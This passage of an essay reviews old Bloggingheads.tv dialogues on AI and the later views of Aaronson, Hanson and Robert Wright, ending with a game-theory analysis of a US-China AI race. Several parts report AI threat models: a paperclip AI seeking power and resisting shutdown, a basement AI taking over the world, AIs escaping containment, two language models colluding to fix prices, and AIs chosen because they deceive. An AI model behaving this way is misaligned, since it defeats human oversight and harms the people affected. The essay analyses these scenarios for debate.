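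Aaronson had the most trouble with the idea that future AIs would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, and they differ only in speed. He thought minds might be similar. A person who thought 10,000 times faster than normal would do about 27 years of thinking in a day, and the rest of us could follow it only in extreme slow motion. This is a fair objection to Vinge's idea that we can't see past the singularity, although someone can copy out each step of a calculation without understanding it. It also offers little comfort to anyone competing with such a mind, because they would follow its thinking too late to respond.

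### A team in a basement

In the dialogue, Aaronson objected to Yudkowsky's picture of a handful of people in a basement working out how to build a safe superintelligence, saying that science doesn't progress that way. One viewer added that if the problem needed much deeper mathematics than anyone had, an isolated group would have little hope, because mathematics is a worldwide effort. But the viewer thought a small group might still finish the job if most of the mathematics had already appeared elsewhere.

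The objection has held up well. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the company spent at least $15 million on computing and that the solution built on an approach pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This was a far larger effort than a basement project. But the objection was about who would build powerful AI. Aaronson needed a separate argument about when, because thousands of researchers with billions of dollars can get there sooner than nine people in a basement.

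The two also argued about whether programmers could give a machine stable values. Yudkowsky asked why programmers who could give it one stable value should expect it to develop others they couldn't control. Aaronson answered that people work like that. Genes influence but don't determine what a child will want, and much of the rest comes from experience.

Yudkowsky's question makes sense if a programmer writes the machine's values into it. Developers now train AIs on huge amounts of data instead, and by 2023 Yudkowsky was telling Aaronson that AIs are "grown more than built" and that it would probably be hard to make them want particular things. This view is closer to Aaronson's answer than to Yudkowsky's question, but Yudkowsky drew a much darker conclusion from it, because a machine that picks up its values in ways nobody controls may end up with values that leave no room for people.

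In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson has since suggested that the Golden Rule, treating others as you would want them to treat you, is a plausible moral universal. Every thriving civilization might agree on it, just as they would all agree that 5 is prime. He claimed only that this possibility should remain under consideration. Faggella, the host, suspected that the rule was mostly a mammalian habit. Even if Aaronson is right, Yudkowsky's paperclip machine would have no reason to follow it.

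### Many worlds and confidence without a test

Much of the dialogue was about quantum mechanics. The theory describes a particle as a combination of several states, yet anyone who measures it finds only one. On the many-worlds interpretation, every result happens, each in its own branch of reality. Other interpretations add a rule by which the combination collapses to a single result, or don't address the question. No experiment feasible in the foreseeable future will distinguish the main interpretations, but Yudkowsky thought many-worlds was as settled as evolution because it needs no extra rule. Aaronson wasn't convinced that it fully explained why we experience only one result. In the comments on his blog, he still defended debating many-worlds, saying that it had led to quantum computing and that an experiment on a brain in a combination of states could in principle rule out some of its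 rivals. Another commenter remarked that Yudkowsky seemed very confident about things nobody had ever seen, "be it strong AI or other worlds". Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one theory to another that fits the same facts, but it can't justify near-certainty when competent physicists disagree about which theory is simpler. Yudkowsky's predictions about AI were easier to test, because people could eventually see whether they came true.

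### How Aaronson changed his mind

Three volunteers, Ethan Dickinson, Daniel Kokotajlo and Rick Schwall, transcribed the dialogue, including Aaronson's forecast of thousands of years, and MIRI later published the transcript. Kokotajlo went on to direct the AI Futures Project and co-write "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast released the day the scenario launched in 2025, he and his co-author Scott Alexander discussed its story, in which AI reaches human level in 2027 and perhaps becomes superintelligent in 2028.

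Aaronson moved in the same direction. In 2023, while on leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on AI safety at OpenAI, he joined Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on Coleman Hughes's podcast. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson said our interaction with AI would largely define this century, but he was agnostic about nearly everything beyond that. He admitted that if asked twenty years earlier to predict where AI would be in 2023, he would have got a lot wrong, and added in his defence that almost everyone would have.

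The three agreed that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty to put the chips that train AI into monitored data centres and ban training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Countries would have to be ready to destroy any data centre that broke the rules. Marcus thought extinction unlikely, partly because it is hard to kill everyone, including the people in Antarctica, but he wanted governments to start drafting treaties. Aaronson worried about causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another. He preferred the method he had recommended in 2008, of breaking a huge problem into smaller ones until some can be solved. He now applied it to AI safety, but acknowledged that there might not be enough time for it to work.

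By September 2026 Aaronson had stopped hedging about Yudkowsky. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in our lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and other sceptics had said it was wildly implausible that a superintelligence would burst out of some hacker's basement without warning. They had said the time to panic would be when signs appeared, such as AIs escaping from containment or solving the most famous problems in mathematics, and he wrote that these signs had now come.

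He also answered Horgan's charge of religion. He agreed that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic faith and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet, but said people no longer had to take the arguments on trust because they could read the front page. He compared this to accepting Jesus only after he has come back on a cloud, which he called "the epistemic bare minimum".

Two months later an AI proved a conjecture that bears Aaronson's name. He and Andris Ambainis had posed it in 2009, the year of the dialogue. It concerns polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. The ones in question have many yes-or-no inputs and a result between 0 and 1. A polynomial's degree is the largest number of inputs it multiplies together. The conjecture says that if the degree is low and the result varies a good deal as the inputs change, at least one input must have a sizeable influence.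 The average of a thousand coin flips shows why the conjecture requires the result to vary. No single flip changes the average by more than 0.001, and the average is nearly always close to 0.5.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explained how the conjecture applies to quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm looks at its data T times, a polynomial of degree at most 2T gives the probability that it answers yes. An ordinary computer can therefore look up the most influential input, put its value into the polynomial and repeat. Once no input has much influence, the result hardly varies, and the computer can predict the answer. The conjecture guarantees that this won't take too many steps. So a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one needs. The result doesn't affect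 the quantum method for factoring large numbers, which relies on a hidden repeating pattern.

According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model. The proof shows that some input has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree. Aaronson was satisfied to have been right and awestruck by the new world he was living in. He was also disappointed that people hadn't found the proof first, because he thought they very likely would have with some more years, and he was tired of the endless stream of solutions.

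More followed that month, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the past week was very much how he had always imagined an AI singularity beginning. He hoped it would be a singularity only for hard mathematics. He also felt for the first time that a proof that P ≠ NP was "not far". In 2008 he had used the P versus NP question to explain why he didn't think about superintelligent AI.

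No AI is yet a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's forecast hasn't come true in full. His range, 2019 to 2109, is so wide that the forecast would be hard to get wrong. But machines have done things that Aaronson expected to be centuries away, and his estimate of thousands of years is no longer credible. Aaronson has conceded the point about how important AI is and how soon it is coming. He hasn't conceded that it will probably kill everyone, and mathematical proofs are not evidence that it will. He had also come to think that the forecasters had a track record, writing in a comment under his post on the Faggella podcast that he saw at least some correlation between how worried experts were and how well they had predicted the current state of AI.

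### Robin Hanson and the copied workers

Hanson, an economist who had shared a blog with Yudkowsky, also appeared on Bloggingheads.tv, on the writer Will Wilkinson's show "Free Will". He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how fast AI would take over and whether it would happen in one place. Hanson set out his own view of the future in the essay "Economics of the Singularity". It appeared with an essay by Horgan in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, according to *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the community site MetaFilter.

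Hanson started from growth rates. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 1,000 years after farming began, and about every 15 years since the industrial revolution. So farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it nearly 70 times faster again. If another change sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

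He then said that brain emulation could cause such a jump. Engineers would need to scan a brain in fine enough detail, know how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and have computers fast enough to run the whole model. They wouldn't need to know how the brain thinks, just as someone copying a book doesn't need to know its language. This avoids part of Horgan's objection about the neural code, though his point that every brain is unique still applies.

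The economic effects come from how easy emulations are to copy. Today a company that wants more skilled workers has to wait for people to grow up and go to school. With emulations, it could train one excellent engineer and run a thousand copies. The number of workers could then grow as fast as factories could make computers, and competition would push wages down towards the cost of running an emulation. The extra workers could build more factories, which would make computers for still more workers, so growth would no longer be limited by the supply of people.

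Hanson's dates and speeds are the weakest part of his argument, because he has only two past jumps from which to predict the size of a third. The argument about copying doesn't depend on them, and it applies to any software that can do a person's job, whether or not it emulates a brain. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before AIs that people had designed from scratch, but so far trained AI systems have advanced much further than emulations.

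Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion, by contrast, could happen inside a single AI and leave the rest of the world behind. In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson described this as an apparently harmless machine in a basement that grows over a weekend until it can take over the world, while its values drift. Both agreed that machine intelligence was coming and would matter greatly. But Hanson thought that improvements come from many places and that firms buy, copy and build on each other's work, so no single project should get far ahead of the rest. In terms of k, the ratio Yudkowsky had put to Horgan, the growth Hanson described could also run away, but the gains would go back into the whole economy rather than into one machine.

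Events have so far favoured Hanson on this point. In November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic analogue of P not being equal to NP. Neither company was far ahead of the other. This doesn't rule out a sudden lead later, when AIs do most of the work of improving AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had this debate outside Bloggingheads, in writing on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and at a live event at Jane Street, a trading firm, in 2011. A book collects their posts and a transcript of the live debate. One of Hanson's posts, "We Agree: Get Froze", argues for freezing one's body after death in the hope that future technology can revive it.

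### Andrew Gelman and Adam Frank

Yudkowsky's 2009 conversation with Gelman was about probability and touched on AI only indirectly. Yudkowsky thought Bayes' rule sets the standard for any good reasoner, human or machine. Under the rule, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing the evidence, called a prior, and multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities.

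Working statisticians like Gelman often invent new models after seeing the data. Suppose a statistician fits a straight line, sees that the points follow a curve, and invents a curved model. The new model had no prior, because nobody had thought of it. If its prior was zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it, since zero times anything is zero. One can defend Bayes' rule as an ideal by saying that an ideal reasoner would have had every possible model in mind from the start, and that inventing a model is how a limited person catches up. But this gives a statistician little practical help in deciding when to give up on a model and look for a new one. Gelman checks whether a model's predictions look like the real data, which can show that something is wrong even if there is no better model yet.

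Yudkowsky also talked on the site with the astrophysicist Adam Frank about science and religious experience, a subject with almost no bearing on AI. Frank has argued that the sense of the sacred is worth taking seriously apart from any doctrine, and that scientists know something like it from their own work. Yudkowsky, an atheist, had written that people can feel awe at the real world without borrowing anything from religion. Both men accept that the experience is real, and neither treats it as evidence for a god. They differ more over whether it helps to call the experience religious.

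## Robert Wright from Bloggingheads to Nonzero

Wright, who ran Bloggingheads.tv, had set out a theory of history in *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (1999) before he turned to AI. He still argues from that theory when he writes about AI.

### The argument of *Nonzero*

The title comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Chess is zero-sum because one player can win only if the other loses. A situation is non-zero-sum when the parties can all gain or all lose. Two people in a leaking boat, for example, will both reach the shore or both drown.

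Wright begins by claiming that technology keeps creating situations of this kind. One of his examples is the Shoshone of the American West. Their families mostly looked for food separately, but a rabbit net could be hundreds of feet long and took several families to use, so anyone who had one had a reason to cooperate with the neighbours. Ships, writing and money gave people reasons to cooperate with strangers far away, and Assyrian merchants were already trading abroad in the second millennium BC. Weapons can have the same effect, because people whose village an enemy could burn down share an interest in building a wall.

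His next premise is that societies compete, and those that organise themselves to exploit these shared interests better grow richer and stronger. Their neighbours copy them, join them or lose to them. This can happen without anyone planning it or being especially kind.

Wright concluded that cooperation has tended to widen, from bands to chiefdoms, states and a trading world. By the end of the twentieth century, many shared gains and dangers were worldwide, so he expected growing pressure for some kind of global governance, though he did not think success was certain.

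An obvious objection is that history has no such direction, since Rome fell and much of Europe became poorer and less organised for centuries. Wright replies that world culture is "fault-tolerant", meaning that useful techniques survive in many places, so other societies carry on when one collapses. This is a good answer for farming and writing, but fault tolerance of this kind would not help in a disaster that struck everywhere at once, which is what he now fears from AI.

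Wright also finds a direction in biology, where cells joined together into bodies and some animals formed societies. *Direction and Purpose in Evolution* (2009), a post on the biology blog Sandwalk about a video of Wright discussing this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, complains that both men neglect chance and treat humans as evolution's best product. Lobsters, ginkgo trees and shiitake mushrooms have lines of ancestors as long as ours. Wright replies to this sort of criticism that only the most complex living things need to have become more complex, and that arms races between predators and prey push them that way. But life began about as simple as it could be, so even random change would eventually have produced some more complex creatures. Human history is better evidence for his theory, because people deliberately copy what works.

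A harder objection is that a shared interest doesn't by itself produce cooperation. Every villager wants the wall, but each would prefer the others to build it. Wright accepts this and says people need ways to communicate and trust one another. Lasting societies found some, such as reputation, law and governments that punish cheats. He also thinks rivalry with outsiders can make people cooperate with insiders, a point listed in the outline of *Robert Wright & the Purpose of Evolution* (Redding and Wright, 2017).

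This causes trouble when the argument reaches the whole world, since a world community has no outsiders. Competition can't force humanity to cooperate either, because a better organised kingdom can replace one that fails to cooperate, but there is no second humanity to replace ours. Wright answers that a common danger can take the place of an enemy. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, he mentioned *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a film in which aliens tell humanity to form a global community and get things under control. He thought AI carried a similar message. It might, but climate change is also a common danger, and it has united countries far less than wars have united their citizens.

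### Wright and Yudkowsky, August 2010

Wright himself talked with Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads in the summer of 2010. The recording was online by 7 August, when a reader named Liron posted a link to it on a discussion site popular with Yudkowsky's followers. The reader was evidently Liron Shapira, who now hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and interviewed Wright in 2026.

Much of the conversation was about whether evolution has a purpose. Wright rejects intelligent design and thinks natural selection can do everything its defenders claim. But he suspects that something may have started natural selection for a purpose, roughly as a person sets a thermostat. Yudkowsky objected that living things don't work together towards any goal. Cheetahs, for instance, get better at catching gazelles while gazelles get better at escaping. Yudkowsky said that evolution has no purpose, and Wright asked how he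 knew.

It was a fair question, because conflict among the parts doesn't rule out a purpose for the whole. Teams in a football league try to beat one another, yet somebody organised the league. But being possible doesn't make a purpose likely, and Wright needed evidence that would look different if evolution had no purpose. He pointed to the rise of complex, intelligent life. One viewer replied that nobody could have observed a world that failed to produce observers, so living in a world that did produce them tells us little about why it did.

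Wright returned to the subject in *Evolution and Higher Purpose* (2016), writing that the biologist Richard Dawkins had refuted one argument for a higher purpose but unwittingly laid the foundation for another. Natural selection gives eyes and wings a function without any mind designing them, so perhaps a larger process of the same kind gave natural selection a function too. Wright also defended the idea in *The New York Times* that month. In *Robert Wright in the NYT* (2016), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne called the article so muddled that it "basically refutes itself". Coyne was harsh, but Wright's hypothesis predicts very little. When Shapira suggested in 2026 that AI might shake Wright's faith in God, Wright answered that he had never said whether that God was good or bad.

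In 2010, Wright asked Yudkowsky why a machine would seek power, reasoning that people want power because of their evolutionary history, which a machine lacks. Wright recalled the exchange in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, his interview with Shapira, and said the conversation had been too short to convince him. He also remembered Yudkowsky as only halfway through changing from singularity enthusiast to pessimist. Shapira told him that this change had happened years earlier, and he was right, since Yudkowsky was already warning about badly designed AI when he met Horgan in 2008.

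Yudkowsky argues that an AI could seek power because power helps with almost any goal. His paperclip machine has no instinct to dominate anyone, but it can make more paperclips if it controls more steel and nobody can switch it off. Wright used to dismiss such scenarios and now says he can't find a way to refute the arguments for them. He told Shapira about an experiment in which two language models ran competing companies. Each was told to maximise profit and could talk to the other, and they ended up fixing prices. Because the models were given the profit goal, the experiment is weak evidence that an AI would develop dangerous goals of its own. It does show that a program can arrive at a forbidden strategy without an evolved drive, which Wright had doubted.

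He has since added his own reason, which is that people will choose some AIs because they deceive. For example, an author doesn't want the AI negotiating a book contract to admit that no other publisher has made an offer. So customers would encourage deception even if it didn't arise naturally in systems that pursue goals.

One viewer in 2010 thought Yudkowsky had won mainly by making Wright argue in unfamiliar terms, and complained that almost none of the historical evidence in Wright's books came up. That was a loss, because Wright knew a great deal about how rival groups come to cooperate, and Yudkowsky's fears later led him to propose an international treaty.

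### MeaningofLife.tv, the newsletter and the end of Bloggingheads

Wright's interest in purpose led him to start his first video site, MeaningofLife.tv, in 2002, three years before Bloggingheads. Greg Dingle developed it, *Slate* sponsored it, and the Templeton Foundation, which later paid for shows on Bloggingheads, helped fund it. Wright interviewed scientists and philosophers, including Dennett, about religion, meditation, consciousness and whether life has a point.

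MeaningofLife.tv later relaunched with the Bloggingheads format of long webcam conversations and added more hosts, among them Horgan and the philosopher Daniel Kaufman. In a typical episode, which the site also posted to YouTube, Wright talked with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who studies how altruism evolves. Bloggingheads covered mostly politics, so Wright used the second site for discussions of Buddhism and philosophy of mind. MeaningofLife.tv was still online in July 2026.

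From 2012 Bloggingheads operated as a project of the Nonzero Foundation, which Wright created. In an undated job advertisement, Wright says he runs both video sites and publishes the Nonzero Newsletter, which then had a circulation of 21,000. He had earlier written a newsletter called Mindful Resistance. In NonZero's *Introducing the Apocalypse Aversion Project*, he offered a paid edition for $6 a month that included the Parrot Room, a weekly after-hours conversation with Kaus. His show, The Wright Show, became Robert Wright's Nonzero in 2022 and appears twice a week, according to NonZero's *Politics, human nature, and tips on averting the apocalypse*.

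On 27 April 2022 Wright announced that Bloggingheads would end. "The era in which Bloggingheads makes sense is kinda over," he said on The DMZ, one of its political shows. The remaining programs would move to their own platforms. By then any two people could record and publish a video call, so hosts had less need for a shared site.

Bloggingheads.tv stayed online after the announcement. On 5 December 2026, it still carried old recordings, including a 2012 conversation between Wright and a viewer who had improved the comments system without pay. New episodes of Nonzero were also still appearing there, and most of the latest were about AI. In one of them, Aaronson returned to discuss with Wright whether slowing AI down could prevent a global catastrophe.

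### *The God Test*

For a 1983 article in *The Wilson Quarterly*, Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples through many simple connected units. In a book excerpt, *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), he admits he didn't grasp the power of Hinton's approach. He had assumed programmers would have to put the meanings of words into a machine by hand. He later wrote a *Time* cover story about the chess computer Deep Blue, but he found its brute-force methods so dull that he made the article about consciousness.

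GPT-4 changed Wright's mind in 2023, when he gave it an elaborate story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. It answered "schadenfreude". Wright told Lichtenberg that this convinced him the model really understood human nature. One good answer can't prove that, but it did show him that his 1983 assumption was wrong, since nobody had programmed the model with a theory of spite.

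Wright's book *The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning* came out on 23 June 2026. He treats AI as a product of cultural evolution, the process by which ideas and tools spread and change, and as a turning point in the history of life. The title refers to the kind of test God sets in the Bible, where people can be saved if they behave better. Wright thinks passing this one requires people to become a cohesive global community. Publishers Weekly called the book "intriguing but unconvincing".

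Wright stresses social upheaval more than any other danger. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century at 4 or 5%, far lower than Yudkowsky would. But he told Shapira that a dystopia was disturbingly likely within about eight years, and that without a change of course there was a good chance of something worse than the Second World War within 25. He expects AI to disrupt jobs, schools, families, romance and mental health at the same time, while huge numbers of persuasive bots try to sway public opinion. Frightened people turn to strong leaders, and AI would give those leaders excellent tools for surveillance and propaganda. When Shapira pointed out that a 5% risk of extinction means 19-to-1 odds of survival, Wright replied that surviving in misery wouldn't count as passing the test.

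These figures are guesses. His eight-year estimate depends mainly on how fast many separate disruptions arrive and whether they reinforce one another, and he has no model of either. The general worry is easier to defend, because it doesn't require superintelligence or an AI with goals of its own.

Wright wants governments to slow AI down. He would support a temporary pause in large training runs, the computations that produce new models, if countries could monitor one another well enough to know that nobody was cheating. When Shapira suggested air strikes on violators, Wright said that such threats might be destabilising. He would start with private talks in which American and Chinese officials admit that AI may be moving too fast for both of them. He was encouraged that a summit in Beijing had led to talks about AI, although both governments seemed mainly concerned with how terrorists or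 other outsiders might use a powerful model. The summary of his case in *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026) adds that people will need new forms of international governance and a wider moral perspective. For Wright, this includes cognitive empathy, the skill of working out how a situation looks to someone else, which a negotiator can use without liking the other side.

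### Two countries in a race

According to Sinica, a podcast about China, Wright thinks the talking point most likely to mislead Americans is "But China!", the argument that regulating AI would let China win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the biggest technology companies use this argument in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings to promote everything from military partnerships to weaker regulation. Wright thinks some of them use it cynically. He considers Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sincere, but calls Amodei's view of the race a "suicidal ideology".

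The talking point about China is a weak objection to ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that these rules affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt. But a pause in large training runs would be a much bigger step, so Wright needs a better answer to the objection in that case.

Suppose the United States and China can each race or hold back. In the invented payoffs below, the American result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

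| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is non-zero-sum, as Wright would say, but knowing that doesn't remove either country's incentive to race. Neither does a promise to hold back, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

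Wright's demand for transparency matters because inspections could help if the two countries face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until it catches the other racing, and then both race. A country that cheats gains 1 for every year it escapes notice, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Once caught, it loses 2 every year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If inspectors need two years to catch it, one year of open racing wipes out its gain of 2.

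The calculation fails if two years of secret work can produce a permanent lead. After an intelligence explosion of the sort Yudkowsky described, the cheat might never suffer the consequences that would otherwise come in later years. If Hanson is right that no project will get far ahead, Wright's proposal has a much better chance.

The best reply to Wright is that America can escape the dilemma without trusting China. Anthropic made this case in a 2026 policy paper, calling for tighter controls on advanced chips and for action to stop Chinese labs copying the abilities of American models. It hoped that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a close race. In the table, the United States fears holding back alone, which gets it a 0. If China lacks the chips to catch up, that 0 might become a 2. The United States could then slow down to make its AI safe without a treaty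 or inspectors, even while China raced, since 2 is better than the 1 it gets when both race.

This is a serious argument, but a lead removes only the fear. If China held back, the United States would still get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it would still be tempted to race. American companies also compete with one another, so a company with a close American rival can't relax even if China is far behind. Wright complained to Lichtenberg that Amodei had long predicted AIs that improve themselves, yet Anthropic had no plan for the global coordination it said might be necessary. He suspected that its financial incentives worked against such coordination. Anthropic declined to comment. China would see the controls as an attempt to leave it with the 0, and would have more reason to build its own chips.

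Wright tries to raise the same American number in a different way. He argues that falling behind would be less terrible than Amodei thinks, because he sees little evidence that China wants to impose its system of government on other countries. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether chip controls can keep China behind and what China would do with a lead. It is uncertain whether Wright is right about the second question, because a country's aims can change with its power, and nobody has yet had the kind of power that superintelligence might bring.

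His other argument is that racing could bring authoritarianism to America "through the back door". If the upheaval lowers America's payoff by 2 whenever it races, racing yields 2 instead of 4 when China holds back, and −1 instead of 1 when China races. Holding back is then the better choice whatever China does, even without an agreement. But Wright also says that China would control the upheaval better than America would. China's payoffs would then hardly change, so it would keep racing, and America's best choice would still leave it with 0. Wright therefore still needs the agreement. His main historical example, Germany between the world wars, is also a weak guide to how much the upheaval would lower America's payoff, because Germany had lost a war and been through an economic collapse.

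Wright is correct that the United States and China would both do better under restraint they could verify than in a race, and they would lose little by discussing it. Until they reach such an agreement, though, his criticism doesn't defeat the case for keeping some chip controls. The controls could even help bring about an agreement if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections of Chinese data centres and opened its own to inspection.
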